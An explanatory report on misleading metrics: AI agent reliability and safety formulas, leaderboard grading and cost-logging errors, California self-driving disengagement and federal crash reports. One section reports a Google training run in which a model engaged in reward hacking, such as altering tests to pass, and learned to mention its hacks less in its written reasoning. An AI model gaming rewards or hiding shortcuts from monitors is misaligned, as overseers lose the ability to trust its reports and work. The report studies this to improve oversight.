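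The inversion was clearer when Liu and Han gave another model, Gemma 4 31B, the opposite instruction, to ask before guessing. The model held back on 70.9% of incomplete requests, up from 59.2%, and its average rose by 4.5 points, but its official score fell in three of the four task categories.

The official score also exaggerates differences between models. Six of the seven models are within five points of one another on Liu and Han's measure, the average for acting and holding back. Their official scores on the incomplete tasks in the 223 pairs range from 32.7% to 58.7%, and most of that spread must come from how well they carry out the other turns. GPT-5.4 ranks sixth by official score but first on Liu and Han's measure, though its first place is uncertain because the averages are so close.

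### Consistent failure

Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures meant to measure an agent's dependability separately from how often it succeeds. For one of these, outcome consistency, an evaluator runs each task several times and calculates p, the share of runs that succeed. The task's consistency is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks.

| Success rate on every task | Outcome consistency |
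|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 20% | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 100% | 1 |

An agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score of 1. If its developers improve it until it succeeds 80% of the time, the score falls to 0.36.

The formula does what Rabanser and colleagues intended. They point out that accuracy can't distinguish an agent that fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. If half of a shop's refund requests involve gift cards, an agent that always gets those wrong and everything else right has an accuracy of 50%. So does an agent that gets each request right half the time, whatever it involves. But the first agent has a consistency score of 1, and the second has a score of 0. The shop can send gift-card requests to its staff and let the first agent handle the rest, but it can't divide the work this way with the second. Rabanser and colleagues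 also cite aviation and nuclear power, where regulators require predictable behaviour as well as good average performance.

Consistency is therefore useful for comparing agents of similar accuracy, but misleading for comparing a weak agent with a strong one. Only an agent that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails can get a low score, whereas a high score could mean that the agent reliably succeeds or that it reliably fails. Pass^k avoids this ambiguity because an agent that always fails scores zero, but it still depends on a grader that can recognise success.

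Five runs per task, the number Rabanser and colleagues used, also push the score up a little. Chance alone will make some tasks look more consistent than they are. With K runs, the expected score for a task is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

where p is now the true chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance on every task should score 0, but with five runs it will score 0.2 on average. Scores from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable. Rabanser and colleagues also thank readers for spotting a mistake in the calculation as an earlier preprint stated it, so anyone comparing published scores should check which version of the formula produced them.

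### A do-nothing agent with a reliability of 0.92

Rabanser and colleagues combine their measures into an overall reliability score, which is the plain average of three parts:

- *Consistency* averages outcome consistency with two other measures, which show how similar the agent's steps are from run to run and how steady its costs are.
- *Robustness* divides the agent's accuracy under difficult conditions by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The difficult conditions are faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
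- *Predictability* compares the agent's stated confidence (from 0 to 1) with the result (0 for failure, 1 for success). It is 1 minus the average squared difference between them.

The silent agent scores very well on these formulas. Suppose it ends every airline conversation in the same way and always reports a confidence of 38%. Its results, steps and costs never vary, so its consistency is 1. Because it uses no tools, faulty ones can't affect it, so its accuracy is 38% under all conditions and its robustness is 1. Its predictability is 1 − (0.38 × 0.62² + 0.62 × 0.38²), or about 0.76. Its overall score is the average of these three, which is 0.92.

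This calculation uses all 50 of the original airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues use only 26, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. A silent agent might pass a different share of the 26, but that would change only the predictability part of its reliability score. Predictability can't fall below 0.75 if the agent's stated confidence equals its success rate, so the overall score would still be at least 0.91.

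Nobody would deploy this agent if its accuracy were reported with its reliability, and Rabanser and colleagues say that their measures should complement accuracy. The risk arises when someone uses the reliability figures alone. The researchers suggest, for example, that an organisation could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot into production. An agent that does nothing would meet both requirements, so the rule also needs a minimum for accuracy.

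### Did agents become more reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted the 26 airline tasks from tau-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that have to search the web and work with files. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on tau-bench and almost none on GAIA.

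The formulas may account for some of this. A model that used to fail a hard task every time and now solves it in half its attempts has become more useful, but its outcome consistency on that task has dropped from 1 to 0. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score, so even an agent that goes from never succeeding to succeeding 80% of the time loses just 0.07 overall. That could hide a small improvement but not a large one. The formulas also don't explain why outcome consistency is low for every model. Agents that always failed would have scored high, so the low scores show that agents often fail when they retry a task they can solve.

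The comparison between large and small models is less secure. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a web page from the same Princeton group, notes that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. It attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary more. That may be right, particularly for the order of their steps. But smaller models also fail more tasks, and the formula counts a task as fully consistent if a model fails it every time.

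A result on GAIA fits this second explanation. Consistency usually rose or fell steadily as tasks got harder, depending on the model, though Rabanser and colleagues note that one might expect it to be lowest on tasks of medium difficulty. The formula would produce both trends if weak models fail the hardest tasks every time while strong models start to make occasional mistakes on them. Comparing models only on tasks that both solve at least once would help separate the two explanations.

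### Harm averaged over the violations

Another of the twelve measures, harm severity, gets worse when an agent stops committing minor violations. A language model checks the record of each task for violations, such as revealing personal data or charging the wrong amount. It gives each task with a violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, according to the most serious violation. The harm severity score is 1 minus the average weight across only the tasks with a violation.

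Suppose an agent handles 100 tasks and commits nine minor violations and one grave one, each in a different task. The average weight is (9 × 0.25 + 1)/10, or 0.325, so the score is 0.675. If its developers then fix all nine minor problems, only the grave violation remains and the score drops to 0.

| Over 100 tasks | Nine minor violations and one grave | One grave violation |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance (share of tasks with no violation) | 0.90 | 0.99 |
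| Harm severity score | 0.675 | 0 |
| Combined safety score | 0.9675 | 0.99 |

Rabanser and colleagues separate the two measures so that readers can see how bad violations are as well as how often they happen. The 0 is accurate as a measure of severity, because every remaining violation is severe, but it doesn't measure how much harm the agent does. A manager who tracked it from month to month would conclude that the repairs had made the agent more dangerous, and could raise the score again by letting the agent make small mistakes.

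The combined safety score moves in the right direction. Its formula is

1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity score)

Multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average weight of those violations gives the total weight divided by the number of tasks. In the example, the total weight falls from 3.25 to 1. Another violation can only add to the total, so the agent can't improve this score by doing more harm.

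Another weakness of the combined score is that it counts one grave violation the same as four minor ones. An agent that exposes a customer's private data once in 100 tasks gets 0.99, and so does an agent that makes four small errors. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would look good on average. They treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint instead. But their combined safety score is itself an average over tasks, so it can hide the same catastrophe. An overseer should also ask for the number of grave violations and a description of each.

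### Fewer words about cheating, more signs of it

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text for signs of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut they didn't intend, such as changing a test so that it always passes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

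Google describes the training run in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not produce Gemini 4 Argon or any other production model. Google reports changes in three different measures between the beginning and end of training.

| Change during training | What it measures |
|---|---|
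| Down 61% | How often hacking-related terms appeared |
| Up 26% | Characteristics of the solutions that go with reward hacking |
| From 11.2% to 36.4% | Share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention |

The first two figures are relative changes, and the third is a share of all reward hacks at each point. If the 61% were a fall in the number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed, hacking would have fallen by almost half while the signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, which would be odd. Out of 100 hacks at the start, the model would have mentioned about 89, and a 61% fall would leave about 35. Open hacks made up 63.6% of the total at the end, so the total would be about 54.

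If the number of hacks instead rose in line with those signs, there would be 126 at the end, about 80 of them open and 46 silent. Open hacks would have fallen by only about 10%. The rest of the 61% drop would come from the model using fewer of the telltale words, or different ones, when it did discuss a shortcut. This seems more plausible, but the total of 126 is right only if hacks and their signs rose at the same rate, which the percentages alone can't establish. Silent hacks increased under either reading, from 11 to about 20 in the first and about 46 in the second.

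In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the amount of hacking-related language stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is some evidence for Google's conclusion that the penalty made the model write less about hacking. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise in signs of hacking, since a model may find more shortcuts as training goes on anyway. Two training runs are also limited evidence for estimating how large the effect is in general.

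An overseer who judged the model by how often it wrote about hacking would have seen a 61% improvement, even as its solutions showed more signs of cheating. The model's reasoning was a fairly good indicator at first, when it mentioned almost nine in ten hacks, but by the end it mentioned fewer than two in three. The official bug count at the company with the Post-it notes was misleading in the same way.

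Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Avoiding the penalty keeps the indicator from getting worse in this way, but the indicator still misses some hacks, since 11.2% were silent from the start. Models may also differ in how well they can control what they write. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro proved unusually good at this on a benchmark created after its release. To estimate how often a model takes shortcuts, developers need to examine its solutions as well as its reasoning.

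## Self-driving cars judged by how often a human takes over

From 2014 to 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars to count how often the technology stopped driving because of a failure or a danger. Journalists and campaigners compared companies by dividing the miles driven by this count. But a company could improve its figure by having test drivers wait longer before intervening, so a better figure could reflect less safe testing, just as an agent can improve some scores by doing nothing.

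### What companies had to count

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode either "when a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or when safe operation required the test driver to switch the system off and "take immediate manual control". For cars without a driver, a deactivation counted when the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it.

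Every company with a permit to test on public roads had to send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a report for each year ending 30 November. The report gave each car's monthly miles in autonomous mode and described each disengagement, including the type of road, the cause, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started it.

The disengagement count left out much driving. According to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), a DMV announcement, companies didn't have to report disengagements in cars operating under a deployment permit, which commercial service requires. They also left out driving in simulations, on private roads and in other states. When a company moved its most dependable cars from testing into commercial service, its average could get worse even though no car had changed, because those cars were no longer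 counted.

The amount of test driving also varied greatly. *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) records a fall from over 9 million miles to 4,498,066 in one year. The total rose back above 9 million the next year.

Insurance Journal (2018) called the metric "one way to measure the reliability of any self-driving system" and reported that Waymo's cars had averaged 5,596 miles per disengagement in the latest year, compared with 1,214 for General Motors' Cruise. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog used the 2025 reports similarly. It said that the robotaxi company Nuro had recorded 244 disengagements, up from 103, and that the data wasn't "exactly a vote of confidence" in a service Nuro was about to launch with partners. Nuro drove 157,561 test miles in 2025, or about 646 per disengagement, but the rise from 103 to 244 means little without the previous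 year's mileage. The DMV warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

### What the count left out

The rule did not account for severity. A driver who took the wheel because a sensor had failed on an empty road added one to the count, as did a driver who stopped the car from hitting a cyclist.

The usual ratio of miles to disengagements also didn't account for the difficulty of the road. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, wrote in 2017 that a minute of testing in San Francisco was about as valuable as an hour in the suburbs, according to techyes' *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*. Vogt had an interest in saying so, since Cruise tested in San Francisco. But even if city streets are only five times as demanding per mile, that difference could explain the whole gap between Cruise and Waymo.

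Companies also had to decide when safety "required" a takeover. Apple reported a disengagement about every 1.15 miles in 2018, while Waymo's cars had gone nearly 5,000 times as far between disengagements the year before. Apple's system may have been much worse, or its drivers may have taken over much more readily, and the ratio can't separate the two. Apple had asked the DMV to "amend or clarify" its position on disengagements.

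The DMV itself has described the rule inconsistently. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for repealing the rule describes a requirement to report any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions", but the regulation covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety. If the DMV could read its own definition that broadly, companies probably differed in how they applied it too.

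### Help from remote staff

A self-driving car can get human help without anyone taking over. The DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a late draft of its new rules, distinguishes between a remote driver, who steers or brakes the car from elsewhere, and a remote assistant, who gives it information or advice in situations it can't manage. Advice alone leaves the autonomous mode on, so it didn't count as a disengagement under the old definition.

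The size of this gap became a public dispute in November 2023, soon after California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The *New York Times* reported that Cruise's staff intervened to assist its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Vogt replied on the forum Hacker News that this figure counted how often a car opened a session with remote staff. He said cars often did so before it was clear they needed help, and many resolved the problem before a person looked, while other sessions were quick requests for confirmation. He said cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time.

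The two figures are compatible. At an average of 12 miles an hour, a car takes 25 minutes to cover five miles, and 3% of that is 45 seconds. The share of time is useful for deciding how many staff to hire, but neither figure shows how well the cars drive without help. Measuring that would require the number of sessions in which a person's answer changed what the car did.

### How a worse fleet gets a better number

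Taking over is often the safe thing to do. Suppose two companies each run the same software for a million miles, and each has 200 situations that worry a test driver. If nobody intervened, the car would recover from 190 of them and crash in the other ten.

Company A tells its drivers to take over whenever they have doubts. They take over in all 200 situations, but one takeover comes too late to prevent a crash. Company B tells its drivers to wait until they are sure. They take over 40 times and prevent four of the ten crashes.

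| Over a million miles | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 200 | 40 |
| Miles per takeover | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Crashes | 1 | 6 |
| Miles per crash | 1,000,000 | about 167,000 |

Company B looks five times better by miles per takeover, but its cars crash six times as often. Without test drivers, though, both fleets would crash ten times per million miles, so these crash rates measure the software and the driver together. They are the right measure of the danger that testing poses to the public, but they don't show whether the cars are ready to drive alone.

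Crashes are also rare. If both companies had the same underlying crash rate, seven crashes would still split six to one or more unevenly about an eighth of the time by chance. Takeovers happen often enough to give a result much sooner, which helps explain their appeal.

Driving easier miles also improves the number. Suppose a car needs a takeover every 1,000 miles in the city and every 20,000 miles on freeways. A company that does 90% of its testing in the city will report about 1,100 miles per takeover. If it moves to 90% freeway driving, the figure rises to about 6,900 with no change to the software. The metric therefore gave companies an incentive to choose easy roads, as well as to tell drivers to wait. In its published reasons for repeal, the DMV doesn't accuse any company of doing either, and a company might have good engineering reasons to test on freeways.

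### California's replacement

The DMV announced on 28 April 2026 that it had adopted its new rules, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules abolish disengagement reports, so the set published that February is probably the last. The new reporting duties start 120 days after the rules take effect, on 26 August at the earliest.

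Companies had argued that disengagements often happen for routine or discretionary reasons, particularly with a test driver on board, and that of the measures under discussion they were the least connected to safety. The DMV accepted this and wrote that it no longer considered disengagements "the most meaningful metric" of safety performance. Companies benefit from a narrower count, but they are right that a regulator shouldn't make cautious test driving look bad.

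Consumer Watchdog had earlier defended the old reports, along with crash reports, as "a window into the state of self-driving technology" in a statement published by Automotive Testing Technology International. The plain-language descriptions of what went wrong could be useful even if the ratio was misleading.

Alongside crashes, mileage and police notices of traffic violations, companies must now report three kinds of event:

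| Event | What counts | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| System failure, with a test driver | The driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | A precautionary takeover |
| Immobilisation, with no driver | The car stops in an active traffic lane, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it | A stop that a remote assistant resolves by advice alone |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second | The same braking where the speed limit is below 35 miles an hour |

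These measures track safety more closely than the old count, but some of its problems remain. A system failure is reportable only if the test driver takes over, so drivers can still lower the number by waiting longer to do so. The company also has to decide whether its driver was responding to a malfunction or just being careful. If working software plans a dangerous turn and the driver stops it, the company might argue that nothing malfunctioned, although the definition also covers driving performance that is "degraded or inhibited". The form for these reports, the *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template*, records the time, place and causes but not how serious the event was.

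Hard braking, like a takeover, is ambiguous, since a car may brake hard because it has made a mistake or because a child has run into the road. The DMV narrowed its original proposal partly because reports of "benign safety maneuvers" could mislead the public. The department has at least given the new measures new names, as DORA did with its recovery time, which should keep people from mistaking them for a continuation of the old series.

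### The federal crash reports

Crashes are harder to dispute than takeovers, but regulators must still decide which ones count. Since 2021, a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report certain crashes. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all of the driving at least some of the time, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises. A crash is reportable only if the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and when it ended, so a company cannot exclude a crash because the system switched itself off just before impact.

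The current version is the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025. It defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. The definition has hardly changed since 2021, but fewer crashes now have to be reported.

An earlier version of NHTSA's reporting requirements made companies report any automated vehicle crash that caused injury or property damage, as the law firm Buchalter explained in *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023). Property damage alone now generally has to exceed $1,000 to make a crash reportable. Below that amount, companies must still report a crash if their vehicle was the only one involved or if it struck another vehicle or an object. The crashes that no longer have to be reported are therefore mainly minor ones in which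 another vehicle hit the automated one.

Some minor injuries may have disappeared from the reports too. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA's defence of the changes, says companies must still report this type of crash if there is an injury. But the order itself requires a report only if someone went to hospital or the crash meets another criterion, such as an air bag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian.

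NHTSA no longer requires companies to report a crash involving a Level 2 system just because a vehicle needed towing, though it still does for automated vehicles. It does not list any type of crash as newly reportable. It also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they have different information, which reduces the number of reports without changing the number of crashes.

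Suppose automated vehicles have 100 crashes a month. In 30 of them, another vehicle bumps into the automated one and causes slight damage. Ten of the others each produce a second report from another company. The old rules require 110 reports, but the new ones require only 70 because they exclude the 30 minor crashes and the second reports. If the fleet then drives 40% more miles at the same crash rate, it has 140 crashes and files 98 reports. Monthly reports have fallen 11% from the original 110, although crashes have risen 40% and the risk per mile hasn't changed.

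NHTSA tries to keep readers from combining the two series by noting the change on its data page and archiving files from earlier versions separately. It also declined to change the 30-second window, partly because that would make trends harder to compare. An analyst who needs a longer series could use only crashes that were reportable throughout, such as those with air bag deployments, and remove duplicates.

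NHTSA defends the changes by saying that the order serves as an early warning of defects. After reviewing thousands of reports, it concluded that a "fender bender" was less likely to lead to useful action. It estimates that the changes reduce companies' annual paperwork from 31,319 hours to 19,208. Investigators can still ask for more information, and they also use complaints and news reports.

That is a reasonable defence for an agency looking for serious defects, but the threshold could hide a pattern of minor ones. If a car often brakes for no reason and other drivers bump into it, none of those crashes has to be reported if the damage stays under $1,000 and nobody is seriously hurt. NHTSA acknowledges that automated vehicles can contribute to crashes even while stationary.

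NHTSA also says its order isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The order doesn't collect total mileage, so a company with twice as many reports may simply have driven twice as far. California now collects mileage, and its crash reports follow the June 2025 federal criteria, which it will keep even if NHTSA withdraws the order.

### Crashes per mile

Published comparisons with human drivers usually measure crashes per mile. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* reports Waymo's claim that, over more than 170 million miles, its cars have had serious crashes and injuries at a much lower rate than human drivers. It also says that some safety advocates question how the company presents its technology.

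The hardest part is finding a fair human crash rate. Robotaxi companies have sensors on every car and must legally report even some trivial contacts, whereas many human drivers never tell the police about a scraped bumper. Comparing all reported crashes would make robotaxis look worse than they are, so Waymo instead compares outcomes such as injuries and air bag deployments, which are more likely to be recorded whoever is driving. It also adjusts for injury crashes that people don't report.

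Crash rates depend on the roads as much as takeover rates do. A national average for human drivers includes rural highways, snow and old cars without modern safety equipment, so a fair comparison needs human crash data from the same streets. Analysts also have to decide whether to count crashes where another driver hit a stationary robotaxi. Including them makes sense for measuring how often people get hurt around these cars, but not for measuring how often the software makes a mistake.

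More serious outcomes are easier to define but take longer to measure. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so ordinary traffic would produce about two deaths in 170 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would still have about a 13% chance of causing no deaths over that distance.

Changing the denominator changes the result. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, an unofficial summary of data from the state's utilities commission, puts Waymo at 7.1 collisions per 100,000 trips in the last quarter of 2025, up from 6.2 the quarter before. If the average trip had become 15% longer, the rate per trip would have risen by about this much with no change in the risk per mile.

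A fleet with a good average can also have a specific dangerous fault. On 17 November 2026, the DMV banned Waymo from every freeway in California after its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones (Price, 2026, *California DMV boots Waymo robotaxis off state freeways after string of incidents*; Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard", which its rules define as a condition with "a substantial likelihood" of severe injury. A driverless car that enters a construction zone and hits nothing isn't counted as a takeover or a crash. It might count as hard braking or a traffic violation under the new rules, but only if the car braked sharply enough or a police officer issued a notice.

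## Leaderboard scores changed by the grading software

The software that grades agents for a public leaderboard can change what a score measures without anyone intending it. Leaderboards rank AI agents by their benchmark scores, and people use them to decide which agents to buy or study. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) audited two leaderboards using only files that anyone can download, without running any agents or calling any language models, and traced a 13-point gap between two agents to the grading software.

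A group at Princeton runs one of the leaderboards, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). The group's paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), presents a shared evaluation system that should remove "common implementation bugs", and tests it on 21,730 episodes from nine models and nine benchmarks. HAL also publishes full records of its runs. The other leaderboard belongs to tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Im used.

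### A general agent 13 points behind

HAL tested nine models on tau-bench's airline tasks in two harnesses. Tool-Calling is specific to tau-bench, and the Generalist is HAL's own general-purpose agent. Liu compared them on the 41 of the 50 tasks whose answer key includes a database lookup or change. The Generalist scored 13 points lower overall, and lower with eight of the nine models. An airline could reasonably have concluded from these scores that it needed a specialized agent.

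The gap arose from the way the Generalist ends a conversation:

1. Tau-bench compares the database with the answer key only when an episode formally ends.
2. An episode ends when the agent transfers the customer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal.
3. The Generalist works until it considers the job done, sends the customer one closing message and exits.
4. If it transferred the customer along the way, the grader has already run. If it didn't, everything depends on how the simulated customer answers the closing message.
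5. The simulated customer didn't ask for that message and usually doesn't answer it with the stop signal. Nothing else happens, so the grader never runs.
6. HAL stores the episode with a score of zero, exactly as if the agent had failed.

The grader scored 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's. The ungraded episodes ended after a median of nine actions, far below any step limit.

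To grade them, Liu replayed the agent's own recorded actions on a fresh copy of the database and applied the benchmark's own rule. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43. Tool-Calling barely moved, because the grader had already scored nearly all its episodes, and the 13-point gap became a tie. (The 0.30 and 0.43 include a tenth model that has no Tool-Calling run. For the nine shared models, the published figures imply a rise from about 0.28 to about 0.42.)

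This is the same choice as in the refund example, but with real data. If the graded fraction on these 41 tasks was also 51%, the possible treatments give very different results.

| Treatment of the ungraded 49% | Generalist's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, as HAL did | 0.30 |
| Drop them | 0.59 |
| Count them as successes | 0.79 |
| Grade them | 0.43 |

Dropping the ungraded episodes would have overstated the pass rate by slightly more than HAL understated it. About 59% of the graded episodes passed, compared with about a quarter of the ungraded ones.

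Readers would expect the accuracy column to show whether the agent did the task, and they had no way of knowing that it also depended on how the agent ended the conversation. Someone could defend the zeros by arguing that a good agent stays until the customer has finished, but readers would still misunderstand what the column measured.

### Which tasks the extra passes came from

Most of the gain comes from tasks where the agent should only look things up. The benchmark passes these tasks whenever the database is unchanged at the end, which is why an agent that does nothing scores 38%. Some of the newly passed conversations may therefore have left the customer without a useful answer. Applying this lenient rule to the Generalist was fair, because it had always applied to Tool-Calling's episodes. But 0.43 may still overestimate the share of customers the agent helped.

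On tasks that require a change to the database, an agent that does nothing fails. The Generalist's accuracy on these tasks rose from 0.28 to 0.33. In all 23 of the ungraded episodes that passed, the agent had made the required change itself, so these were plainly false failures. Judging by the per-model figures, regrading turned roughly 77 recorded failures into passes, so these 23 account for about 30% of the gain. The Generalist's tie with Tool-Calling is based on both kinds of task combined, so it doesn't show that the two harnesses are equally good when a customer needs something changed.

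Nor does it hold for every model. These four show the range:

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist as published | Generalist with every episode graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Grading every episode moved all nine comparisons toward the Generalist but changed which harness scored higher for only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Generalist still trails with seven models, five of them by three points or less. Gaps that small are weak evidence of a real difference, because each figure comes from one or two runs of about 41 episodes, and one episode is worth 2.4 points in a single run. Across the 27 archived runs of the two harnesses, regrading reversed the order of 48 of the 351 pairs.

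The harnesses also differ in ways unrelated to grading. For example, Tool-Calling puts the airline's policy in the model's instructions, while the Generalist has to open a file to read it. An overseer can use the corrected scores to compare the two harnesses as built, but not to measure how much generality alone lowers a score.

### The grader's actions in the agent's record

Liu had to deal with another error to find out which episodes the grader had scored. Tau-bench works out the correct final database by resetting the data and carrying out the answer key's actions. It uses the same function to carry out the agent's actions, and that function adds every action to a single list. HAL saved the whole list as the agent's actions, including any from the answer key.

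As a result, 68% of the 2,334 public airline records contain actions by the grader. In 58 of them, the agent never used a tool, but the record shows the complete correct sequence of actions. Anyone studying how agents handle reservations from these records would credit those agents with perfect work, and a developer who trained a model on them would partly be training it on the grader's solutions.

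Replaying the stored actions should reproduce the stored score. For records whose answer key has at least two actions besides ending the conversation, the scores matched only 70% of the time. After Liu removed the grader's actions, they matched 92% of the time.

The grader's actions usually come at the end of a record. But when the Generalist transfers a customer to a human, the grader runs at that moment and the harness adds the closing message afterwards, so the grader's actions end up in the middle. Liu's first version of the audit, from September, counted an episode as graded only if the record ended with the answer key's actions. It therefore wrongly classed 73 of the Generalist's episodes as ungraded, which made the Generalist's graded fraction look about ten points too low.

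Liu published a correction on 2 November, and all figures here are the corrected ones. The first classification rule was sensible and, like the errors it was meant to find, gave a believable result. The new classification has better support, because when Liu reran the grader at every recorded ending, it reproduced the stored score for all 1,951 graded records. Replaying only the agent's own actions matched the stored score in 84% of the Generalist's graded episodes and 97% of Tool-Calling's. In nearly all the mismatches, the original grader had passed an episode that the replay failed, so 0.43 is more likely to understate than overstate the Generalist's score under the benchmark's rule.

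### Costs counted twice

HAL reports each run's cost and accuracy so that readers can judge whether a more accurate agent is worth the extra money. Agents often call models through a wrapper, a layer of software around the model provider's own program. For each of these calls, HAL's logging tool records an entry for the wrapper and another inside it for the call itself. Both entries list the same response and the same number of tokens (the units of text that providers charge for). HAL added up all the entries, so it counted these calls twice.

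The error distorted comparisons because it didn't double every cost. Whether the entries were nested depended on the harness and the provider. Of 134 runs with logs, 70 had exactly twice the correct number of tokens and 46 had exactly the right number. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, Liu found correct costs for all ten runs of one harness and roughly doubled costs for most runs of the other two. Over all the runs Liu could check, the reported cost was 36.5% too high.

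HAL's page for the airline tasks, *TAU-bench Airline*, lists Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning effort at $149.98 for a run that actually cost $74.99. It also lists what appears to be the same model and harness, without the extra reasoning, at $69.78. The page doesn't show whether HAL doubled that cost too. If it did, the extra reasoning roughly doubled the cost for two more points of accuracy, as a reader would conclude from the listed figures. If it didn't, the extra reasoning cost only about 7% more.

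The HAL researchers knew about the duplicate entries and removed them before analysing the agents' conversations for their paper, but the code that calculated the cost column still included them. Braintrust, a company that sells logging software, describes the same kind of overcount in a support note, *PydanticAI integration counts wrapper spans as LLM calls*, and tells customers to filter out the wrappers before they calculate costs.

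### Old conversations, new grading code

When benchmark developers fix a grader, they can keep old results comparable by running the new grader on saved conversations instead of paying to run every agent again. Tau2-bench has a command for this. Liu installed four versions of the benchmark and regraded public files under each, changing the grading code and the task data separately to see which changed the scores.

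The developers handled the change well for the banking tasks. In the notes for release 1.0.1, they warned that banking scores from before and after the release were not comparable. They also said that the grading fixes would only raise scores, apart from one corrected answer that could cause a task to fail. Liu's regrade is consistent with this, since no pass became a fail. Even so, applying the new grading code to the same conversations reversed four of the 136 pairwise orderings among the 17 agents on the leaderboard and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

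Release 1.0.0 had changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Its notes list the fixes but don't include a warning against comparing old scores with new ones. When Liu regraded four older files, the verdict changed for 77 of 800 episodes, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. These changes partly cancelled out, so the models' scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points. That was enough to swap the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Someone who regraded one model's file but used the old score for the other would be comparing results graded by different criteria.

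The telecom scores fell because of a software error. In these tasks, the agent and the simulated customer each have their own tools. In a "solo" recording, there is no simulated customer and the agent operates both sets of tools. The regrading command identifies solo recordings by one agent name. Four files came from a closely related solo agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt the test environment without the customer's tools. Every recorded action that used one of those tools failed with a "not found" message.

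An earlier version might have stopped there, but release 1.0.1 had made replays more lenient so that old files would still work after the tools changed. The command printed a warning for each failed action, carried on, and graded a final state that lacked all of the customer's changes. The four scores fell by 0.59 to 0.82, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17. A similar file from the agent the command did recognise kept its original score, which suggests that the name check caused the drops.

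In this report's terms, the banking and airline scores are redefined metrics and the telecom scores are wrong. A reader who sees only a new score can't tell whether the metric was redefined or the score is wrong. Tau2-bench now keeps results from version 2.0 on a separate tab, with a warning not to compare them with earlier results.

Terminal-Bench, now at version 4.0, puts similar information in its version numbers. A change in the first number means users should rerun their agents, a change in the second means they should regrade saved runs, and a change in the third means they can keep their old results. By that convention, the banking fix should have been released as 1.1.0, because 1.0.1 would mean that nothing affecting the scores had changed. The convention also assumes that regrading works, which the telecom files suggest is worth checking.

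### Why the numbers looked right

The problems came from combinations of parts that different people had written at different times. A programmer who reviewed any one part would probably have approved it, because each was reasonable by itself. Adding up every logged entry is a natural way to make sure that no cost is missed. Grading a conversation when it ends makes sense, and replaying the answer key in the real environment is the most faithful way to find out what the database should contain. Lenient replay keeps old files usable.

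The results also fell within the range readers expected. A zero looks like a failed task, and $149.98 is a believable price for 50 conversations with an expensive model. Even 0.17 could be a weak agent's true score. Liu found the errors only by recalculating the scores from more detailed records.

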